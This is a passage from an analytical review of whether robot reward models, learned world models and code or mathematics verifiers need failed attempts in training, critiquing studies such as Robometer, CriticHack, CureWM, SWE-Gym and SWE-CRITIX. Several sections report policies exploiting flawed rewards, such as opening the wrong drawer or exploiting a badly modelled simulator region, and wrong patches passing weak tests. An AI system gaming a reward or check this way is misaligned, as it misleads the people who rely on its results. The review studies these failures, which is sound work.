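*Robometer* credits failed attempts with the largest gains in ranking, which its results support in LIBERO but not on the new scenes. In LIBERO, preferences raised τ by 0.11 and failures raised it by another 0.18. On the new scenes, preferences made from successes raised τ by 0.23 and failures by 0.10. When one kind of pair at a time was removed from the full recipe, τ fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without reversed videos, to 0.56 without different-task pairs, and to 0.59 without failed or suboptimal attempts. Much of the progress-only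 model's weakness came from a lack of negative examples of any kind, and those made from successful demonstrations corrected a good part of it.

The LIBERO result is less impressive than it looks. The original training set had 1,709 successful demonstrations, and the developers more than doubled it by adding 1,929 failures. They didn't train a version with 1,929 extra successes instead, so some of the gain may come from having more data. They also created the failures in both the training and test sets the same way, by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to each action. The τ of 0.92 therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise a kind of failure it has already seen, which is useful but not surprising.

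Dataset size is less of a concern for the new scenes because mixed-quality sources make up only a small part of the million recordings. But those sources also add different robots, tasks and camera angles, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the failures.

Including failures in the training data did little for a weaker model, a 500-million-parameter network not built on a pretrained vision-language model. The developers trained it with the same objectives, but its τ was −0.14 in LIBERO and 0.01 on the new scenes, no better than guessing.

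Better ranking also led to faster robot learning, at least in simulation. The developers used the LIBERO versions as rewards for two tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policy learned fastest when its reward came from the version trained with failures. It then needed between a quarter and a half as much practice as it did with a reward given only on completion.

### How Robometer compares with other models

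On the new scenes, GVL had a τ of 0.19 and RoboDopamine 0.45, though RoboDopamine was at a disadvantage without its usual goal image. The closest competitor was RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues, whose two model sizes scored 0.50 and 0.47. RoboReward learns partly from successes relabelled with instructions they don't fulfil.

*Robometer* includes a fairer comparison, in which Robometer learned from RoboReward's 45,000 recordings and reached a τ of 0.55. The training method therefore accounts for 0.05 to 0.08 of the gain over RoboReward, and Robometer's own dataset accounts for the remaining 0.09. That dataset is more than 20 times as large as RoboReward's and differs in many ways besides the failures it contains.

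Robometer also worked better than RoboReward as a reward for training a real arm. The task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. A pretrained policy succeeded in 20% of trials, and about 45 minutes of practice raised this to 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the policy to repeat the mistake. Each success rate is from 20 trials.

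Chen independently tested Robometer on 459 recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots. Its AUROC was 0.82, but its balanced accuracy was 60% at a pass mark of 0.5, so it ranked successes above failures fairly well, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff for separating them. RoboJev scored 0.89 and 78% on the same measures. It is several times larger than Robometer and receives different images, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the effect of training data.

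RoboJev is better compared with the model it started from, because Chen gave both the same images. RoboJev had trained on 52,598 further records, including many real policy failures. With this extra data, balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2% on the SO-101, a type of arm in its training data. On the unfamiliar labs and robots, AUROC went from 0.900 to 0.890, a difference small enough to be chance.

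This doesn't isolate the effect of failures, since Chen added successes at the same time. For some sources, he also penalised RoboJev for moving away from the original model's answers, which limits how much the training could help or harm it. A version without the penalty did worse on the unfamiliar robots, at 0.847. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that adding many failures will fix a reward model everywhere.

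### The wrong drawer

A reward model trained on many failures can still miss an important kind. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm tried to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. The reward model Robometer separated successes from failures in general with an AUROC of 0.85, but from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance.

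The overall AUROC of about 0.85 is a weighted average, so it doesn't show how poorly the model detected wrong-drawer attempts. These made up about 17% of the failures and had an AUROC of 0.54. For the other 83%, mostly attempts that made no progress, the AUROC works out to about 0.91 (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

Luo and colleagues then trained the policy on Robometer's score. Before this training, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. On a real arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% with the completion reward.

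The wrong drawer doesn't have to outscore the right one for this to happen. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the original policy. When the penalty is strong, the frequency *p*(*c*) of an outcome *c* changes according to

d log *p*(*c*) / d(1/β) = E[*r* | *c*] − E[*r*],

where *r* is the reward. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes were far above average, so both grew, at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing.

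Robometer's training data included mismatched instructions, half of them from within the same dataset. When *Robometer* paired videos of different tasks, the model picked the one that matched the instruction 98% of the time. But a video of someone folding a towel is easy to rule out if the instruction is to open a drawer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

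They conclude that training sets need failures in which the robot does the right thing to another object in the scene. They infer this from Robometer's mistakes and didn't test it by retraining the model with such examples. Their fix instead changes the footage that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, render the frames again and have Robometer score the new frames. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

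### Human rankings from RoboArena

Tian and colleagues make the broadest case that reward models need examples of bad behaviour, and they test models against human judgment. Their data come from RoboArena, a scheme for evaluating robot policies at many sites. An evaluator picks a task, and several anonymous policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting conditions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100, then compares two of them and briefly explains the preference in writing.

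Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, they checked whether a reward model ranked the two in the same order as the human scores. They tested GVL, running on GPT-5; RoboDopamine, which its developers had fine-tuned on progress labels; and ReWiND, which they trained themselves on Open X-Embodiment, using altered successful demonstrations as negative examples.

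The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 52–62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate video from the researchers' own lab, a robot lifts a lid and hits a bowl it was supposed to avoid, but all three models' scores keep rising.

Tian and colleagues blame the scarcity of real failures, but this part of the study can't separate that from the difficulty of the tasks. They did not vary the amount of failure data between picking and tool use. Tool use is harder to see and to do, and its estimate rests on 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing. *Robometer* notes that the vast majority of RoboArena attempts fail. If no policy manages to wipe the whiteboard, the human evaluator has to rank failed attempts, and a second evaluator might well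 rank them differently. Without a measure of how much evaluators agree, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to the models.

The scoring rule may also contribute, because Tian and colleagues add up a model's rewards over the whole attempt. A slow success with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would total 3.0, while a quick attempt that drops the object at the end, with rewards of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, would total 3.3. The failure would score higher even though the model's reward fell sharply at the drop.

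A second experiment did vary the failures, by adding examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt, which requires no retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Descriptions with images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on the harder ones. When the prompt also gave a reward for each moment of the failed attempt, accuracy improved by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

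This is better evidence that failures help, and it suggests that seeing a failure helps more than reading about one. But the descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks that GVL then had to score, so the examples also conveyed what those evaluators cared about. None of the three prompts added successful attempts instead of failures, so the comparison doesn't show whether any extra footage of the task would help. The moment-by-moment rewards also contained human input, because the researchers sampled ten sets from GVL and kept one that agreed with the evaluator's preference. And an improvement from examples in a prompt doesn't establish what the same examples would do in training.

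### Touch, web video and written rules

The models may be limited more by missing sensory data than by a lack of failures in their training data. A camera doesn't record force, touch or sound, which may be needed to tell whether a grasp was secure. Tian and colleagues respond that people judge the same behaviour accurately without such signals. This is convincing for spilled nuts or a bumped bowl, but weaker for RoboArena, where an evaluator standing beside the robot could have noticed things the cameras missed. *Robometer* itself lists contact forces and grasp stability among the things its model can't detect until they become visible.

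Another objection is that vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. Tian and colleagues reply that these accidents are a poor substitute for robot failures that people have judged. Newer general models strengthen the objection. In Chen's tests on unfamiliar labs and robots, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached an AUROC of about 0.86 from only four frames, against 0.82 for Robometer with the whole video. But Chen's test measures whether the robot finished the task. Tian and colleagues' complaint is largely about how the robot did it, and four frames can easily miss a collision on the way.

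Engineers could also write the reward by hand. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, can express a rule such as "keep the cup upright until it rests on the saucer". Such a rule needs no examples of failure and is easier to debug than a neural network. Tian and colleagues accept these advantages but doubt that anyone can write rules for everything a robot might meet outside the lab. They expect handwritten and learned rewards to complement each other.

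In the drawer experiment, the simulator's completion reward, which is a written rule, raised success with little change in wrong-drawer failures. It could raise success because the simulator reports each drawer's position, so the rule only had to check whether the middle drawer had opened by at least 54 millimetres. But in a real kitchen, a system has to determine from camera images which drawer is open and how far. If that system is a learned detector, it will need examples of drawers that are not quite open and of the wrong drawer open.

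## Learned robot simulators that predict success for failing actions

A reward model can score video of a real attempt, but if a world model generates the video, a lab can judge an action without carrying it out. The result then depends on two learned models, and a lack of failures in training can make either one less accurate. For example, if a cup would fall in reality but the generated video shows it landing on a saucer, even a perfect reward model will accept the attempt.

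### How a prediction replaces a trial

The world model takes a picture of the starting scene and a sequence of actions, and generates video of what follows. A person or a reward model then labels the video a success or a failure. Some world models also output a value, which the lab can use as the score. This number should be higher for actions that lead to success.

Testing a whole policy requires a loop in which the policy chooses a few actions, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy chooses its next actions from those frames. An early error in the generated frames can therefore change everything the policy does afterwards.

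In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define "optimism bias" as the share of failing action sequences for which the predicted video shows success, which is the simulator's false acceptance rate. They measure it by altering successful actions in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing early or tilting the wrist. Optimism bias was widespread across the 12 model configurations they tested. Larger models did not reliably follow actions better, and realistic video was a poor guide to whether a model followed them. They also warn against trusting a low bias rate when the video is too poor to show a recognisable success.

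### One action per scene

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that models trained mostly on successes learn what usually follows from a scene and give the actions little weight. *World Models Dream of Success* includes a short proof that this is possible with such data.

Suppose every scene *x* in the training data appears with only one action sequence, *a* = π(*x*). For any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*), define *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)), which depends only on the scene. *f* and *h* give the same prediction on every training example, so they have the same training loss. For example, if every picture of a cup beside a saucer is paired with a successful grasp, a model can predict success from the picture alone, and may then predict success for a grasp that misses the cup.

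Pairs of different actions from the same scene, one successful and one failed, remove this shortcut. A predictor that uses only the scene must give both actions the same probability of success, so its lowest possible log loss for the pair is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, reached at 50%. A predictor whose log-odds are higher by Δ for the successful action can reduce the loss to 2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2)), or about 0.25 when Δ = 4. Adding failures from other scenes doesn't remove the shortcut, because the model can learn that some scenes end badly.

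The proof shows that a network can use the shortcut, but not that a trained network will. A network may still learn about an untried action from similar scenes where someone tried it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found that pretrained models mostly fail to predict how a robot's actions affect objects, and that some also fail to predict the arm's motion. They altered grasps in a simulator so that objects slid, tipped or slipped, then compared the predicted motion with the real motion. The best of five models had only 10.4% less error in object motion than a baseline that copied the first frame, and two did worse than the baseline. Those two also did slightly worse than the baseline on the gripper's motion, while the other three beat it by more on the gripper than on the object. Cosmos3 Nano, for example, beat it by 38% on the gripper's motion but by only 3%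 on the object's. It often wrongly predicted that the object would stay where it started, so a model that is insensitive to actions doesn't always predict success.

### Carrying out altered actions

*World Models Dream of Success* introduces CureWM, which adds the missing comparisons to a released model's training data. The researchers divide a successful demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place. They keep the actions before a chosen moment and alter the later ones with MiraBench's perturbations at increasing severity. A slight tilt of the wrist may be harmless, so they label each altered sequence only after a conventional simulator or a real arm has carried it out. They use a type of perturbation only if its failure rate never falls as severity rises.

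They then add the failures and the surviving successes to the original data and continue training with the original objective. Failures get a target value of 0, and successes get a reward that shrinks by 1% for every step left before completion.

In simulation, they applied this to Cosmos Policy, a model that outputs actions, future images and a value. They trained it on 2,000 official recordings plus 242 failures and 580 successes from LIBERO-Goal, one of four LIBERO task suites. The baseline trained for just as long on the official recordings alone. In the table, any value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

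| Suite | Training | False acceptances | False rejections | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Baseline | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| | CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Baseline | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| | CureWM | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | Baseline | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.466 |
| | CureWM | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
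| | CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

The baseline could not distinguish success from failure on LIBERO-Goal, even though 300 of the official recordings were failures. Repeating those failures to add 822 training records still left the false acceptance rate at 78.3%. A simulator can therefore ignore actions even when its training data includes failures, which the proof allows.

The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9% and went as high as 43.0%. Most of the demonstrations used to build the test also appear, unaltered, in the official data, and only 53 of the 484 test failures come from demonstrations that do not appear there unaltered.

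The improvement was also uneven. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but stayed near 0.5 for shaky contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false rejections almost doubled, from 35% to 68%. Tilted wrists account for about 70% of the extra false rejections on LIBERO-Goal, so the model seems to have learned partly that a tilted wrist means failure. But it also got better at separating successes from failures with the same type and severity of perturbation, where average AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.714.

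Training on some perturbations did not reliably help with others. When the researchers left out every tilted-wrist example, false acceptances of tilted-wrist failures fell from 83% to 75% in one group of 24 but rose from 58% to 70% in another of 33. Results were better for weak grips and early releases when those examples were left out.

### Discrimination and general pessimism

A simulator may accept fewer failures because it has learned to score successful actions above failing ones, or because it scores every action lower. False acceptances alone are not enough to tell which.

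LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, shows the difference most clearly. The model accepts only 2.5% of failures there, but it also rejects over 99% of successes. This may be partly because the reward shrinks with distance from success, so a success 100 steps away has a target of only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A lower pass mark would then accept some of the successes, but an AUROC of 0.493 means no pass mark would separate them from failures.

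The researchers also made a model deliberately pessimistic by labelling all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that succeeded. This model wrongly accepted 10.3% of the failures used in training, compared with 16.9% for CureWM. But it gave successful actions an average value of just 0.147, and it did much worse than CureWM on new failures, accepting 57.9% of them.

Their most informative comparison varied the source of the failures. They ran the released policy 8,000 times and collected 238 natural failures. They then trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures made from demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successes and the same number of training steps.

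| Added failures | Mean value, successful actions | Mean value, failing actions | Gap | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| The policy's own failures | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| Altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

Training on the policy failures reduced false acceptances by 12 percentage points, but mostly by lowering values for failing and successful actions alike. The average value fell by 0.049 for failing actions and by 0.038 for successful ones. With altered demonstrations, it fell by 0.131 for failing actions and by 0.010 for successful ones.

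This doesn't show that manufactured negatives are better than natural failures in general. All the test failures were altered demonstrations, a kind of failure that only one of the models had trained on. The researchers didn't test the models on fresh policy failures. The two sets also differed in when the failures began and what went wrong, so the shared opening actions may not fully explain the result.

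Pessimism and poor calibration matter less when a lab is choosing among actions than when it is reporting a success rate. But better discrimination doesn't guarantee better choices. When the researchers used the improved values to choose among candidate actions, they found no statistically significant gain in task success.

Training on failures can also harm a model that both controls the robot and predicts outcomes. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, 5,000 steps of training with altered grasps reduced Cosmos Policy's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Removing the training signal that taught it to reproduce failed actions raised this only to 20, but restored its success at closing a double door from 23 to the original 30. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) uses separate models for control and prediction. Adding 8,000 failed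 attempts at a pushing task lowered an imitator's success rate from 15.1% to 13.6%. The same attempts improved the world model, and the success rate of the best policy trained inside it rose from 20.5% to 22.5%. The average gain was only 1.2 points, within the variation between runs.

Zhao and colleagues found that learned simulators need to train on both successes and failures. Training on simulated attempts, nearly half of them from failed trajectories, reduced Cosmos3 Nano's error in object motion by 28.2%. It also reduced the error in predicting how the outcomes of two actions diverge by 43.3%, which is closer to a test of discrimination. The model learned how objects respond to bad contact from failed grasps, while successful grasps were the most useful for learning how a held object stays put. But the error fell more on clips without failures (37%) than on clips with them (21%), so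 part of the gain probably came from adapting to the simulator that generated the attempts. For another model, DreamDojo, the same training increased the error in object motion by 21%.

### Results on a physical arm

CureWM also tests its method with Ctrl-World, a video prediction model, on a real arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The model was trained on 90 failed replays, 24 successful replays and 31 ordinary successes, while the baseline was trained on only the 31 ordinary successes. For each test failure, the paper compares the prediction with recordings of the real outcome and of the success the failure came from, to see which it resembles more.

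Over two rounds of tests, the baseline's prediction looked more like the successful outcome than the failed one for 27 of 30 failing sequences, while CureWM's did so for 10. CureWM distinguished failing actions from successful ones rather than predicting failure more often for both. In the first round, the average score fell by 0.211 for failing actions and by 0.025 for successful ones.

Three people who didn't know which model had made each video judged the predictions for 15 failing sequences. A majority judged that 8 of the original model's predictions showed success, compared with 13 by the automatic measure. For CureWM, the majority found 0, compared with 6 by the automatic measure. The automatic measure therefore overstated how often both models predicted success, but it was right that CureWM did so less often.

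CureWM had more than four times as many distinct recordings as the baseline. Adding the 24 successful replays to the baseline's data didn't reduce its 15 false acceptances in the first round, so extra successes alone don't explain the result. Training on cup failures didn't help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

### The right success rate with the wrong failures

Labs often validate a world model by checking whether policies that succeed more often in reality also succeed more often in the model. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show that this check can hide large errors about how policies fail. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in seven world models and in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator that served as the reference.

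The best model, DW05, had an average correlation of 0.597 with the reference simulator on the policies' success rates, but a correlation of only 0.052 on how often each policy failed at each stage of a task. Chance variation can't explain the low correlation, because rerunning the reference simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 with its own earlier results. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference attempts and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A lab that used DreamDojo to generate failures on this task for training an evaluator would get too few grasping failures and too many placing failures.

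World models also missed the point at which a small change makes a policy fail. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes whose reference success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the difference. For example, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The test is somewhat strict, because a model that predicted the same drop a few degrees later would also score badly.

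*WorldFailBench* doesn't compare models trained with and without failures. It establishes the weakness, but the link to filtered training data is an inference.

### Learning about failure without recording it

Carrying out altered actions requires a simulator or hours on a real robot arm. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having people mark visible mistakes in generated videos, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. It trains a reward model on these marks, alters recorded actions, and uses reinforcement learning to steer the world model away from videos that the reward model flags as defective. Human judges found interaction defects in 48.1% of videos before this training and 6.3% after.

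Plausible video can still be wrong, however. A video in which the gripper misses and the object stays on the table looks plausible even if the real grasp would have held. GE-Sim 2.0, another world model, had a defect rate of only 7.5% in the same test, but in *WorldFailBench* its correlation with the reference on stages of failure was about zero (−0.004).

Li and colleagues did check outcomes in a separate test of 240 policy attempts. DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, against 12.9 for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue also distinguished successes from failures better, accepting 12 of 144 failures where Ctrl-World accepted 26, and rejecting 11 of 96 successes where Ctrl-World rejected 13. But the two models differ in much more than this training, and the test did not include DreamTrue as it was before that training.

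A result in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this concern. The researchers fine-tuned their world model, Prophet, only on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE dataset, yet it still generated realistic failures in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact.

The evidence for this is a set of example videos, with no measured rate of false acceptance. Stopping short is also among the easier failures to predict, because the model only has to follow the arm. And before Prophet was fine-tuned on successful attempts, it was trained on a broad mixture of robot data, including two collections of robot "play", which may have included failures.

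The stronger evidence is that practising inside Prophet raised policies' average success rates by 6 to 18 percentage points, as measured in a separate simulator. The training method updates a policy using the differences between the scores of several predicted attempts. If Prophet had shown success every time, the policies would have had nothing to learn from. A model fine-tuned on successes can therefore distinguish success from failure well enough to be useful, at least after broad pretraining.

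In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining a world model was not enough for it to predict outcomes reliably on new tasks. They first trained the model on 35,000 simulated attempts, including failures, and then on a small set of successes and near misses for each new task. After both stages, its videos showed the correct outcome in 92% and 90% of cases on two simulated tasks and 90% on a real one. When they left out the near misses, the figures fell to 60%, 66% and 54%. They didn't replace the near misses with extra successes, so the second model also had less data, but the drop is large.

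Even with near misses in its training data, their first simulator had a flaw that a policy learned to exploit. The robot was supposed to push a cube into a dustpan, but during training it settled on moving in front of the cube, which the simulator modelled badly. The researchers ran the trained policy on the real arm, added its successes and near misses to the data, and retrained both the simulator and the policy. The success rate at pushing the cube rose from 27% before any practice in the simulator to 40% after the first round and 53% after retraining.

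## Code and mathematics models trained on solutions that pass

Developers of code and mathematics models can easily collect failed attempts. A language model can attempt one problem a hundred times in minutes, and a program can check each result. The usual training method still discards the wrong attempts, because it trains a generator to imitate the correct ones.

### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a model writes many solutions to each problem, and a program compares the final answers with a known one or runs tests on the code. Developers then train a model to imitate the solutions that pass, as in filtered behaviour cloning for robots. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept at most four different correct ones. If 30 of the 100 were correct,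 this method would discard 70 wrong solutions and at least 26 correct ones.

Coding agents work over many turns, reading files, running commands and editing code until they submit a change. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 2,438 practice tasks from real GitHub issues, each with a working codebase and tests. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of issues it resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 tasks, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The fine-tuned model then made six attempts at every practice task. Only 868 of these roughly 14,600 attempts succeeded, so training a model to imitate only the successes would discard the other 94%.

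The model may not benefit much from all of the 868 either. When Pan and colleagues added them to the training data, its score on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suspect that the extra data would have helped with a stronger model or a better training method.

Rejection sampling discards wrong solutions and abandoned attempts, in which the agent runs out of turns or never submits a patch. It also tends to lose corrections. An attempt that goes wrong and recovers can still pass the tests, but it takes longer. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues kept at most two successes per task and preferred those with the fewest turns. The cap kept easy tasks from dominating the data, but the preference for short attempts favoured those that needed no correction.

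Filtering can also remove whole tasks. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for coding agents and dropped every task that no attempt had solved. They point out that such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. Some are probably just hard, though, and dropping them leaves the reward model with no examples of failure on those tasks. Robometer likewise dropped instructions that its robots had never carried out.

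### Wrong solutions that pass

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. A checker that tests only the final answer would keep this solution, and a verifier trained on the checker's labels would learn to accept crossing out digits.

Setlur and colleagues found signs of this problem in generators. They trained a model on more and more of its own correct solutions to each problem in a fixed set. Accuracy eventually stopped improving and sometimes fell. They attribute this to irrelevant or incorrect steps in solutions that still reached the right answer. The labels can also hide good steps, because a solution with a wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one bad one.

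For code, the label is only as accurate as the tests. The formula for resampling with an imperfect verifier applies here. If the tests pass every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones, 29% of the patches that pass are wrong when the agent is right 20% of the time, and 66% when it is right 5% of the time. Weak tests therefore contaminate the training data most on hard tasks, where a developer has the fewest real successes.

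Tests can also be too strict. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from GitHub are often overly specific, and that some are unrelated to the issue the agent was asked to fix. A correct patch that fails such a test enters the data as a failure. They expect a large and varied dataset to average out this noise, but don't estimate how many labels are wrong. Averaging works for random errors, but it won't help if the tests consistently miss one kind of bug, such as a crash on empty input, because every patch with that bug is then labeled "success".

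### Verifiers trained on rejected solutions

Developers of verifiers realised early that they needed wrong solutions in the training data. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled solutions from a language model, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a classifier on all of them. At test time, they used the classifier to choose among many candidate solutions.

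Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to self-training in *V-STaR*. An earlier method, STaR, repeatedly samples solutions from a model and retrains the model on the correct ones. V-STaR trains its generator the same way but also keeps the incorrect solutions from each round, pairs them with correct solutions to the same problem, and trains a verifier to prefer the correct ones. As the generator improves, its mistakes change, and the verifier gets new examples of them without extra sampling. Test accuracy on mathematics and code rose by 4% to 17% over earlier self-training and verification methods. Because both the generator and the verifier differ from those in the alternatives, this result supports the method as a whole but doesn't measure how much the failures alone contributed.

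Pan and colleagues did much the same for coding agents. They took 1,318 successful attempts, added an equal number of randomly chosen failures, and trained a model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an attempt had solved its task. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two answers. Choosing the best of 16 attempts by this score raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of tasks, so this method achieved about half of the possible gain.

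The researchers also varied the source of the attempts used to train the verifier, which had to judge attempts by the fine-tuned model. When it trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, the success rate of its choices from up to eight candidates levelled off at around 22%. When the training data also included the fine-tuned model's own attempts, the rate reached 27%. This fits the idea that a verifier should see the failures of the generator it will judge. But the successes in the training data changed as well as the failures, and the researchers had only half as many successes from GPT-4o and Claude as from their own model, so the amount of data may also have mattered.

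None of these experiments includes a verifier trained without failures. That comparison would not be very informative, since a yes-or-no classifier trained only on "yes" examples would learn to output "yes" every time. Without it, though, the success of trained verifiers is weak evidence about how *much* failure data they need.

### When a label looks doubtful

Some developers keep the wrong solutions and then filter again. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier that writes out a step-by-step check of a solution before it answers "yes" or "no". For training data, they sampled up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions to each of a set of grade-school problems. A language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, then wrote several checks of every solution, using a correct solution for reference.

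The program that labelled the solutions sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format and accepted right answers that came from bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution's checks only if more than half of them agreed with the program's label.

This is an agreement filter, and it removes some of the most useful negatives. For the pupil who crossed out the sixes, the program marks the answer correct but most of the checks mark the reasoning wrong, so the filter drops the solution instead of keeping it as a failure. It also drops a wrong solution that is plausible enough to pass most of Gemini's checks, because the program rejects it. The filter can't distinguish this case from a good solution that the program rejected because of its formatting, since the votes are the same.

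How much the filter weakened the verifier is unknown, because the researchers don't compare it with one trained without the filter. Showing Gemini the correct solution should have reduced the harm, since it makes errors easier to spot. Using the resulting verifier to select among solutions raised accuracy on the grade-school test from 73% to 93.4%. One test problem priced two streaming services at $10 *each*, and a wrong solution charged a total of $10 for both. A conventional verifier gave that solution a score of 0.999, while the one that wrote out its checks gave it 0.0015.

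Correct solutions were useful beyond serving as labelled examples. Verification improved when the model was also trained to write them, although too much of this training made verification worse. Collecting more failures is therefore not the only way to improve a verifier.

### A verifier that flagged 51 failures out of 14,704

A general-purpose model can be poor at recognising failed coding attempts. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that reasons before answering, on 43,445 attempts by a larger coding model. Of the 14,704 attempts that had failed their tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B flagged 51 as failures, accepted 12,555 and gave no usable verdict on 2,098.

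They then trained it in two stages. The first used 10,390 attempts, with one success and one failure for each of several thousand issues. GPT-5.5 compared each pair and explained why one attempt had worked and the other had not, and the smaller model learned to reproduce these explanations and verdicts. The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 109,000 further attempts, half of them failures, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the tests and −1 otherwise.

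| Judge | Successes accepted | Failure recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Base model | 85.4% | 0.3% | 56.6% |
| After supervised training | 67.3% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 64.1% | 78.1% |

After supervised training, the model caught nearly two thirds of the failures but also rejected a third of the successes, so its accuracy was slightly lower than that of a judge that accepts everything. Reinforcement learning then led the model to accept most of those successes but barely improved failure recall. On R2E-Gym, one of the three sources of tasks, failure recall fell from 64% to 52%. Hu and Chong suggest that failures are more varied than successes and that their signs can be subtle.

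The experiment doesn't show that the base model was lenient because failures had been removed from its training data. Nobody trained a second copy of the base model on unfiltered data, and there are other possible causes, such as the length of the records or a general tendency to agree with any claim in a text. The improvement after training doesn't establish the cause either, because the training added successes, explanations and practice with the answer format as well as failures. The yes-or-no verdicts also don't show how the base model ranked the attempts. It could have given failures lower scores on average while still passing nearly all of them.

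Hu and Chong also filtered their own data. They started with 258,000 attempts, including 103,000 failures, and removed 16% of the attempts because they were longer than 64,000 tokens (word fragments) or had no patch. Failures made up 40% of the attempts before filtering and 34% of the test set afterward. If the test set is typical of the remaining data, about 70% of the dropped attempts were failures, and the filter removed more than a quarter of all failures.

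Losing the attempts with no patch is harmless, because a developer can catch a missing patch with one line of code. Losing the long attempts matters more, since agents that get stuck tend to go on for longer. The researchers applied the filter before they set aside the test data, so the final failure recall of 64% was measured without any such attempts.

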